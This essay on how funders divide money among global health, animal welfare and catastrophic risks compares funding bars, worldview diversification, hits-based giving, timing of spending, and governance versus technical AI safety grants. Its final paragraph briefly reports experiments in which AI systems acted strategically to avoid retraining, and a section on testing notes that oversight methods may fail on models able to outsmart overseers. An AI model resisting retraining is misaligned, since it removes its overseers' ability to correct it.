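Changing inputs one at a time by hand soon becomes unmanageable when so many are uncertain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model in 2023 that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number. The model draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges and calculates the result of each, including cases in which a project backfires and causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

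For existential risk, 150,000 combinations of inputs were far too few. When the model allowed for a long future, the average result was positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of combinations. Nearly all the value came from rare combinations in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space. The date of extinction and the speed of expansion mattered more than any other inputs, and there is hardly any evidence about either. The model therefore counts only the next thousand years by default.

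The model also draws each input independently, which could be a serious mistake. In an example from Rethink Priorities, projects are more likely to backfire when humanity can expand quickly. Failures would then be concentrated in the futures with the most value at stake, and work on existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value.

In May 2026 the organisation began to allocate money with a newer model, through a Cross-Cause Fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model covers factual questions and also moral ones, such as how much to discount the future and how far to avoid gambles that will probably achieve nothing. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*. A short quiz, the Donor Compass, lets donors enter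 their own views.

Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities defends this approach in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, arguing that a funder who refuses to model these questions still answers them implicitly. That is true, but an explicit answer can be biased too. One reader of the Rethink Priorities announcement complained that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none seemed to have a special interest in global health.

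A funder can get much of the benefit of these estimates without adopting anyone's recommended split. In the worked example, biosecurity loses its lead over AI once k falls below about 6.4%, so the funder can investigate whether k is above that threshold before making the grant.

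## Dividing a budget among risks and over time

A foundation with an estimate for each risk could give every dollar to whichever risk looks best at the time. With estimates this weak, one wrong input can move the whole budget. Under the invented figures from the previous section's worked example, the foundation with $50 million a year would give it all to biosecurity, because even the last dollar there would remove more risk than the first dollar for AI or nuclear weapons. But if each doubling of biosecurity spending removes 5% of the biological risk instead of 10%, biosecurity gets nothing, AI gets about $48 million, and nuclear weapons get the other $2 million.

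The table compares spending the whole budget on one risk with splitting it evenly between biosecurity and AI. The figures are the reduction in risk, in chances per 100,000.

| Use of the $50 million | If a doubling removes 10% of biological risk | If it removes 5% | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to biosecurity | 41.5 | 20.8 | 31.1 |
| All to AI | 28.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
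| Half to each | 37.0 | 25.8 | 31.4 |

The even split has the highest average result because the first $25 million in each field buys more than the second. It is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is always close to the best. Funders have several rules for dividing money under this kind of uncertainty, and these rules sometimes conflict.

### Equalising returns against a funding bar

In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, Berger describes the organisation's traditional approach as "marginalist". Staff move money towards the funds where the next dollar would do more good, until it would do about the same good in every fund. That common level is the funding bar, and the organisation funds any grant that clears it, whatever the cause.

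Under this rule, a funder spreads its money only once it is large enough to push down returns in its favourite field. On the invented figures, a $50 million foundation would have no reason to diversify. A $200 million foundation would give about $120 million to biosecurity, $76 million to AI and $4 million to nuclear weapons, because its own grants would use up the best opportunities in biosecurity.

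The bar for funding depends on how much money is available. The charity evaluator GiveWell sets its bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). As its donation forecasts rose in 2026, it lowered the bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. It expected the change to allow about $90 million in grants that year that it might otherwise have turned down.

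Coefficient Giving expresses the bar for its global health and wellbeing work in different units. At "1,000x", each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. The bar was about 2,100x in 2023 and 2,000x at the end of 2025, and the organisation halved it to 1,000x in July 2026. With a lower bar, the weakest grants do less good per dollar, but total good still rises because there are more grants.

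To apply a common bar, funders need common units, which are hard to agree on even in global health, where the evidence is much better than for catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programmes. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, many of which support research or policy work, about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. A similar exercise in 2022 found a gap of only 27%.

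Coefficient Giving gave both sets of researchers equal weight and used a "fudge factor" of 1.6 to convert between the two scales. It also gave GiveWell slightly more than the calculation suggested, because it suspected that it favoured its own work. Those corrections are sensible, but a threefold disagreement between two teams that share methods and values is reason for caution. Estimates for AI governance and pandemic prevention rest on less evidence than either team had, so a funder should not move money between them just because one seems 50% better.

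### Worldview diversification

Equalising returns also assumes that a funder can measure all the good it does on one scale. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) starts from cases where this assumption is doubtful. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or how to act under uncertainty, and they are often hard to separate.

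One of his examples compares helping people with helping hens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages spared roughly 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, the campaigns produced the equivalent of 100 hen-years per dollar. A donor who values a hen's year as much as a person's would find the campaigns 10,000 times better than the charity, and a donor who thinks hens don't suffer in a morally relevant way would find them worthless. Very few positions in between would make the two about equal.

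Karnofsky argues that diminishing returns can justify splitting a budget among worldviews, even for a funder that cares only about expected value and might otherwise put everything behind its favourite. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder finds ten worldviews plausible and thinks that one is five times as good as each of the others. Splitting the money equally would achieve 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best one would achieve 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, giving everything to the favourite does more good only if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

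This argument is much weaker for a small funder. In a field that already spends $600 million a year, raising a foundation's own grants from $10 million to $100 million would achieve about nine times as much under the previous section's formula, rather than twice as much. Putting the whole budget into one field would then achieve more than splitting it across ten, even if that field were only 10% better than the other nine. Karnofsky was writing for an organisation that could transform several fields at once, which few funders can do.

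Karnofsky also had an argument for dividing the budget that doesn't require a common scale. He imagined people with different values who have to agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will put some of it into each person's most important cause. On his figures, the rich person would give up half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and everyone else would gain far more than they could have managed alone. He also saw a practical benefit in dividing the budget, because a funder with experienced staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if its views change.

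In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend partly on how likely the worldview is to be right, how much is at stake if it is, and what agreements its supporters might make with supporters of the others. The shares also depend on how a funder distinguishes one worldview from another. A funder that treats AI accidents and AI misuse as separate worldviews may give AI two shares, although the risk is the same.

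Fixed buckets also conflict with a common funding bar, because money can't move from a bucket with weak opportunities to one with strong ones. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether diversification deserves extra weight. Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thinks the comparison of returns already captures any such benefit.

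A foundation that works only on catastrophes diversifies less than it seems to when it splits its money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, because the case for all three may rest on the same belief, such as that future generations matter as much as people alive today. It might do better to set aside part of its budget for each side of the disagreements that would change its grants, including whether extinction is far worse than a war that most people survive and whether very powerful AI will arrive within five years.

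### Hits-based giving

Most work against catastrophes will probably achieve little. Hits-based giving accepts this because a few large successes can justify the whole portfolio. When Open Philanthropy introduced the idea in 2016, it wrote that it was open to work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. By the same reasoning, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths as being as valuable as preventing 500 for certain.

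A funder who follows this rule needs to make many grants or be very patient. If ten independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail. With fifty grants, the chance is about 0.5%. But if each grant has only a 1% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that all fifty fail. A small foundation could choose its grants well for a decade without a single success.

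The main danger of hits-based giving is that bad judgment can produce the same record. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Berger's letter shows why such a count would help. He describes small early grants to groups that wanted to allow more housing, a cause that now wins major reforms. He also says the organisation worried in 2015 about hiring Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal programme because he was only a couple of years out of law school. Bollard's team has since helped improve the lives of billions of animals. These results are impressive, but calculating a hit rate also requires knowing how many similar bets failed.

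A funding bar is also least reliable for high-risk grants. Suppose Coefficient Giving estimates that a policy grant is worth 2,000x, twice its bar. If GiveWell's researchers are right to be three times more sceptical, the true figure is about 670x, which is below the bar. A funder can't remove that uncertainty, but before each grant it can write down what would count as success and when it should be visible, then later count how many grants succeeded.

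### Giving one person a whole problem

Berger still thinks it is useful to weigh trade-offs at the margin, because there is not enough money for all the good opportunities and some budget decisions remain zero-sum. But nearly every Coefficient Giving fund had a larger budget in 2026, and he wants staff to spend less time on these trade-offs and more on ambitious goals.

His reason is that many of the organisation's best grants were far above the bar but did not exist until its staff created the opportunity, by recruiting a founder or practically building the grantee. A funder that only ranks the proposals it receives will miss such grants. Creating them takes a lot of staff time for every dollar granted at first, so the work looks inefficient to anyone trying to get the most from this year's marginal dollar.

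For his alternative, Berger borrows the term "general manager" from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who argues that more of the world's important problems should have one. A general manager takes responsibility for solving a problem, not just for choosing good grants. Berger's example in biosecurity is Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a co-author of the study of natural extinction rates, who joined in 2019 and leads the organisation's pandemic work. His recent projects include the four-part plan against engineered pandemics and efforts to reduce the danger from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

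Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a programme that applies the idea, called Launchpad Funds. The programme offers $200,000 to $10 million for developing a new fund and $10 million to more than $50 million for one that is ready to operate. Each fund has one manager with a budget, the authority to choose the approach and responsibility for the outcome. Coefficient Giving favours funds that could eventually spend $100 million or more from other donors. The programme covers global health and wellbeing, not catastrophic risk.

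A funder would find it hard to hold a manager accountable for preventing a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1%, a manager who achieves nothing still has about a 90% chance of a decade without one. The funder therefore has to judge the manager by intermediate results, such as how many respirators are in storage or how quickly a detection system finds an unfamiliar germ.

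Strong ownership can also make a funder overconfident. Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A simple funding bar offers some protection, because a good proposal can clear it even if it doesn't fit the funder's strategy. A foundation could also reserve part of each budget for proposals the budget's manager didn't ask for, and have someone else decide which of them to fund.

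### Spreading bets within AI

Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it diversifies its AI funding and looks for work that seems useful across many possible futures. He has personal reasons for caution, since he initially doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and for several years he half expected progress to slow. By March 2026 he regarded continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that this kind of extrapolation can also drive financial bubbles.

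Spreading bets protects a funder if its favourite theory is wrong, but it can also lead the funder to neglect work that is valuable in only one future. An emergency plan for very powerful AI arriving within a year would be nearly useless if the AI took twenty years to arrive, so a funder that insists on work that is good in every case may never pay for the plan. Coefficient Giving has partly dealt with this by asking Claire Zabel to build a team that prepares for short timelines, the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

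A funder that does not rely on a single theory still needs people who can compare several. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving researchers on broad AI strategy, left the organisation. Berger was glad that outside organisations now do such research, but he thought a good theoretical paper was still far from a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding an internal research team to develop such plans. Until Coefficient Giving does so, there is some risk that it will diversify only by funding whatever good applicants propose.

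### Two funds that made different choices

Founders Pledge divides its catastrophic-risk programme into four parts: AI, biosecurity, great-power conflict together with nuclear weapons, and an experimental portfolio for ideas that don't fit elsewhere. It says it works this broadly because it looks for gaps left by the largest funders, and every field has them. In biosecurity, it wants to bring in new donors so that important work doesn't depend on one funder. It also says that some of its most effective grants came from staying open to unexpected ideas.

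The four parts share the thesis that safety depends on cooperation between great powers. This gives the programme some coherence and lets a small team use the same diplomatic contacts for AI and nuclear weapons. It also makes the portfolio less diversified than it appears from the list of risks, because grants in several parts of the programme could fail together if unofficial talks between rival powers achieve little.

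EA Funds narrowed its focus when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The new one started with a new full-time team and about $1 million, and concentrates on technical AI safety and AI governance. For now, it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only if it overlaps with AI, because the team sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them.

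The outgoing managers closed the old fund because they had other work that seemed more valuable and because many more funders now made AI safety grants, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which one of them wrote. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal work and risk for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. A belief that pandemics and nuclear war mattered less was not among their reasons. They gave the new fund a different name because they thought the old one's reputation reflected their own judgment, which the new team had not yet had a chance to match.

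The old fund had already become mostly an AI fund in practice, so the change is weak evidence about the relative value of AI and biosecurity grants. It is better evidence that a fund with a million dollars and a few employees probably can't judge proposals in several technical fields.

The managers' plan for the remaining $3.7 million or so illustrates another way to divide money. They will give about a quarter to the new fund and distribute the rest themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving. A donor who can't decide between two outlooks can split the weight equally between an evaluator who holds one and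 an evaluator who holds the other.

Small donors who want to cover several risks now have fewer choices. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which had given over $3.5 million to work on reducing risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, closed in 2026. Longview explained that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention and that its strength is advising major donors.

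*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains what Giving What We Can, which advises donors, will do now that both of the funds its own fund relied on have closed. It approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's nuclear fund was ready to be evaluated. Giving What We Can's donors hold a range of worldviews, so it doesn't expect to send all the money to Longview's fund even if that fund passes. It will keep the rest until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027. Waiting is a reasonable way to protect donors from a poor choice, but a donor who believes the next few months are critical may prefer to give elsewhere.

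### Spending now or waiting

Money that a funder doesn't spend this year can earn a return and pay for more work later. The Founders Pledge article *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) argues for waiting. American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, which roughly doubles an investment every decade. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge started in 2021, could therefore grow from about $2 million to about $16 million by 2054 without new donations. The article also says that waiting could multiply a gift by 750,000, which would take 200 years at 7% a year.

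Waiting has benefits besides investment returns. Research may reveal better opportunities, and a reserve lets a funder respond quickly to an emergency such as a new pandemic. Founders Pledge calls this "watch then pounce".

The case for holding money back weakens if it might arrive too late. Suppose investments grow by 7% a year and good grants stay equally effective. If there is a 3% chance each year that the decisive period for a risk will pass, $1 million held for ten years is worth about $1.45 million in expectation. If the chance is 10%, it is worth only $0.69 million. Waiting and giving now are equally good when the chance is about 6.5%. Someone who thinks the most important decisions about AI will probably come within five years should therefore spend most AI money now, while a funder concerned with asteroids could wait.

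Founders Pledge acknowledges that shorter AI timelines have made some donors reconsider. It advises them to hedge by giving to both the patient fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends money now. This is a form of worldview diversification over time, and it likewise doesn't determine how much a donor should give to each fund.

Another difficulty is that a reserve is useful only if the people in charge can recognise when a large payment is justified. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, which reports its size as $3.2 million, makes large grants only when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises, and otherwise gives one tiny grant a year to stay in practice. Its four grants from 2022 to 2025 total about $12,000, including $5,393 to METR for measuring AI capabilities. Its committee may be right that no moment since 2021 has justified a large payment, but it has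 also seen no clear example of a moment that would. A funder who sets up a reserve should agree on triggers in advance, such as a new pathogen spreading in several countries, or set a date by which it must spend the money.

Absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field's organisations can spend well in a given period, limits how fast a funder can act. Coefficient Giving found in its early years that AI safety had too few skilled people and too little agreement about what to do. By early 2025, its technical team thought the main constraints were now people and funding rather than a lack of useful research directions, which helped justify a rapid increase in grants.

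The Transformative AI Fund's team thinks that organisations that can hire people and run projects are now the scarcest resource. This view favours many small experiments. The fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, because a first $25,000 can decide whether a founder tries an idea at all. The outgoing manager of the old fund doubts that a shortage of staff hours for assessing grants is the largest obstacle to spending billions well, and would rather improve people's ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked. That approach favours relying on people who spend most of their time doing the work themselves.

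### Forecasts of giving from AI wealth

How quickly to spend also depends on how much other donors will give. The most influential forecast comes from Ransohoff's (2026) essay on a "third wave" of American philanthropy, published in May. She estimates that about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets could support $37 billion to $100 billion in giving a year. The lower figure assumes that donors spend 10% of the assets each year. She expects the assets to come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic as they sell shares to the public.

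Berger told Smith that this spending rate would mean roughly $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was repeating what follows from Ransohoff's assumption, not predicting it himself. In a July 2026 debate published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he called 10% a reasonable guess but stressed that the value of the two companies and the speed of giving were very uncertain. He also said that $40 billion is less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States, and about as much as the country cut from its foreign aid in 2025.

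Sceptics mostly criticise how slowly the ultra-wealthy give. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, as saying that they usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites a journalist's finding that MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney are almost the only major billionaires who have consistently given away 10% or more. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (2026), Hughes-Smith is similarly cautious because the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, has a disappointing record.

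The table applies different spending rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion, and to half that amount in case the companies' shares fall.

| Share spent each year | Basis for the rate | Giving from $370 billion | Giving from $185 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Usual giving by the ultra-wealthy (Allardice) | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 5% | Legal minimum for US private foundations | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
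| 10% | Ransohoff's lower forecast | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 20% | Average for donor-advised funds (Berger) | $74 billion | $37 billion |

The 1.2% rate can't fairly be compared with Ransohoff's 10%, because it describes gifts from people's whole fortunes, while the 10% applies to money already intended for philanthropy. A person who has pledged 80% of their shares differs from a typical billionaire. Still, early evidence gives little support to the higher rates. Berger thinks roughly half the expected money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Over eight months in 2026, the foundation committed about 0.6% of its assets.

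Much of the rest may sit in donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into one gets the tax deduction immediately and can decide years later which charities to fund. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that such averages hide large differences between donors, some of whom empty their accounts quickly while others leave them untouched for life. Young employees with demanding jobs may be especially likely to postpone the decision.

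Reich also explained how the forecast could be too low. Many of the new donors expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years. If they believe it will bring general abundance, or might first cause a disaster, they have a strong reason to give quickly. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether they act on their predictions.

The amount that all causes together could absorb is a poor guide to how much a catastrophic-risk funder's own fields could. In the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), one article argues that the world can spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposes developing and distributing vaccines for diseases of the poorest people. A reader of Ransohoff's essay points out that $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 to existing American nonprofits. The first article and the reader are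 probably right that plenty of worthwhile work could use the money. But existing charities such as food banks can't test AI models for dangerous abilities, so AI safety and biosecurity could remain short of capable organisations even if large sums flowed into philanthropy.

### Spending ahead of the money

Because of these expectations, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion in July of that year. The increase nearly doubles the total it had previously committed to those recommendations over a decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge.

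The main argument is that funders as a group do more good when their combined spending stays steady from year to year. Suppose other donors will give a field $10 million this year and $30 million next year, and a foundation has $20 million to spend over the two years. If returns diminish in the same way each year, the foundation should spend all $20 million now, so that the field receives $30 million in each year. Holding half back would leave good projects without money this year and pay for weaker ones next year.

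Spending early also gives organisations time to grow. GiveWell's research team went from 38 people to 79 in two years, and it expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving saw AI as a further reason to spend early. If the technology goes well and makes the world much richer, poor countries may need less help later, so a fixed sum for global health would do more good if spent sooner.

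The plan could fail if the expected money doesn't come. In the example above, suppose other donors give only $10 million next year instead of $30 million. The field's funding would then fall from $30 million to $10 million, while an even split would have kept it at $20 million in both years. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and effective altruist organisations lost money they had expected. Coefficient Giving accepts this risk. It says future funding may not materialise, but in September it judged that funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

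Catastrophic-risk funders can't simply copy Coefficient Giving's surge in funding to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell partly because health programmes can expand by giving more people the same vaccines or bed nets, while advocacy and scientific research are harder to expand. Even so, it had warned in December 2025 that practical limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending the original $175 million within the year. A sudden billion dollars would be much harder to spend in AI safety, where funders often have to wait for a founder or a skilled researcher before making a grant.

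A funder that expects a large influx of new money can still prepare by paying for training, new organisations and people who can run them. It should ask each grantee what would happen if next year's budget returned to its old level. If the grantee would have to make many of its staff redundant, the funder can commit a second year's money at the start or pay for slower growth.

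## AI: paying for governance or for technical research

A foundation that has set aside $10 million for AI safety has to choose between governance work and technical research. Each side has four main arguments. Most of them are sound, but several support a narrower conclusion than the one their side draws.

### Arguments for governance

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A safety method prevents harm only where developers use it. Some won't use it unless someone makes them. | Pay for rules that make them use it. |
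| Competition | A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A rule that binds them all removes that penalty. | Pay for common rules. |
| Independence | Companies already pay for safety research on their own models. They don't pay for outsiders to check them. | Pay for outside oversight. |
| Leverage | Governments have far more money and authority than any foundation. A small grant can influence how they use both. | Pay to inform and persuade governments. |

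The strength of the adoption argument depends on how well the safety methods work. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies are building dangerous models, and each would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe without a safety method. Four use one and the fifth doesn't. A governance grant could get the fifth company to adopt the method. A research grant could improve the method, halving the risk that remains at the other four.

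| Share of a company's risk that the method removes | Total risk now | If the fifth company adopts the method | If research halves the risk left at the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

When the method is poor, persuading one more company to use it barely helps. When it is very good, most of the remaining danger comes from the company that ignores it, so governance achieves more. The two grants are about equal when the method removes two-thirds of the risk. (The example assumes that they cost the same and are equally likely to succeed.)

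Methods for keeping AI systems from pursuing goals of their own are probably closer to the first row than the last. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research noted that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their own safety specifications. Some security precautions may be closer to the last row. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen write that companies neglect improvements they could make because the work takes researchers' time away from making models more capable.

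Competition is one reason for that neglect. Many current and former employees of leading AI companies have said, publicly or to Berger and Oehlsen, that they feel trapped in "regretful racing". They would prefer to move more cautiously, but they think rival companies will speed ahead anyway. Berger and Oehlsen cite chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, as a precedent. No company or country had a reason to stop making them on its own, so governments had to act.

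The precedent also shows why a rule has to apply in many countries. A ban in one country might only have moved production of the chemicals elsewhere, and a law that slows AI companies in one country could similarly move AI development elsewhere. Competition doesn't discourage every kind of safety work, however. Customers want products that work, and better safety has been a large part of recent progress in self-driving cars. The competition argument is therefore strongest for precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

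Companies do pay for some outside checks, so the independence argument needs a correction. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its grants, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, include one for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. But companies spent over $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, about 20,000 times the size of the fund. More company money would not fully solve the problem, since a company that pays for its own audit can often choose the auditor.

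This argument supports independent work more than it supports governance. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants, lists projects that nobody has started or that need more organisations. They include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Auditors need technical researchers to test models, so a funder persuaded by the independence argument might end up funding the same kind of people as a funder who prefers technical work.

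The usual evidence for leverage is the Nunn–Lugar Act, which helped former Soviet states dismantle nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (Muehlhauser, 2020) describes how the Act came about. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterwards to draft the law with the senators' staff. Nunn later recalled that he and his colleagues built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks.

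The foundations had paid for a report and a meeting, and the law provided hundreds of millions of dollars. But the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived, so Congress might have passed something like it anyway. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it might never fund anything in AI governance that had as much impact.

Bad government policies can have effects as far-reaching as good ones. Berger and Oehlsen give the example of American ethics boards, which the government set up after serious abuses in research on human subjects. The boards have prevented abuses, but they now often delay valuable, low-risk studies for months. A 1970 environmental law meant to reduce pollution often delays or blocks clean energy projects. The wide reach of government policy is therefore a reason to fund policy work only if the funder has good grounds to think the policy will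 help.

### Arguments for technical research

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing methods | A rule that requires safe models needs a way to tell which models are safe. Nobody has a reliable one. | Pay for research before rules. |
| Reversal | A policy lasts only while a government supports it. Governments change their minds. | Pay for work that politicians can't undo. |
| Wrong rules | Some rules would do more harm than good. Funders often can't tell which. | Pay for work that is less likely to backfire. |
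| Lasting value | Anyone can use a published safety method. It works the same way under any government. | Pay for research. |

Rare behaviour shows why the missing methods matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Even if a law required companies to run the test, the test would miss the problem about 99% of the time. The Coefficient Giving call for research therefore asked for ways to examine a model's internal workings and estimate how often it will misbehave, without waiting for the behaviour to appear.

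Regulators can find even simple tests hard to use. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that the same model can get different scores on the same test because researchers didn't record the testing conditions. It warns that rules without good tests will produce only the appearance of safety.

A new rule can create demand for tests of AI models, so research doesn't always have to come first. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Before that date, Founders Pledge and its members gave two groups $700,000 to develop ways of measuring whether models manipulate people. Some rules, such as the whistleblower protections in the AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, need hardly any new science. The same bill would also have required risk assessments, which do depend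 on good tests.

That veto is one of several setbacks that support the reversal argument. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called progress on AI policy in 2024 disappointing. Much-discussed US Senate forums in 2023 had led to no meaningful legislation the following year, and a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation had appeared. Founders Pledge says political support has weakened for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release and took years to build.

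Political support for safety can also return. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing the US government to test advanced models for hacking ability before their release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Funders can try to make a policy harder to undo, too. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's safety institutions. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving sought people who could build cross-party support that would survive a change of power.

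Election results don't undo technical research, but new AI models can make it outdated, and a new generation of models often arrives sooner than a new government. According to the 2025 call for research, many methods that might help keep early human-level systems safe would probably fail on much more capable ones, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. A general theory of how AI systems behave would stay useful for longer, but nobody knows whether researchers can develop one in time.

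Technical research can also backfire, because a method that makes a model easier to control may make it more useful, which could encourage companies to release powerful models sooner. Open Philanthropy acknowledged some uncertainty about whether its technical grants might backfire, but had encountered this uncertainty more often in governance.

### Not knowing which rules to seek

In his 2020 account, Muehlhauser looked for "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the chance of good outcomes from transformative AI, which he defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He found few such goals. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might reduce political conflict by making economies grow or leave too little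 time to prepare.

He called this problem "sign uncertainty" because the funder doesn't know whether success would have a positive or negative effect. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of no effect is instead 40% and there is a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Funders who practise hits-based giving can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

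On the same numbers, a funder might have reason to pay for policy research before advocacy. Suppose the funder's bar is $50,000 per unit, so the riskier grant only just clears it. A study that reliably identified the harmful cases in advance would avoid 20 units of expected harm, worth $1 million at that bar. It would also free the grant's $1 million for other uses in one case out of five, worth another $200,000 on average. The study would be worth up to $1.2 million in total, more than the grant itself. No real study is that reliable, but a good one could inform many grants.

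Open Philanthropy reached a similar conclusion. It paid for training, scholarships, advice to governments and companies, and research into how AI might develop and which goals would help. Its main grantees included GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It also funded advocacy for the few goals it had come to trust, such as better ways to be highly confident that an advanced system will behave as intended.

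Even cautious grants can have disputed effects. Open Philanthropy estimated that between 35% and 90% of its 2017 grant to OpenAI had supported governance work. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2026 post thinks the grant looks terrible in hindsight. Nine years later, it is still uncertain whether the grant did more good than harm, because judging that requires knowing how OpenAI would have developed without the money.

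In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's old questions and described what had changed since 2020. In experiments, AI systems had acted strategically to avoid retraining, so some of the risks were no longer purely theoretical. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority.

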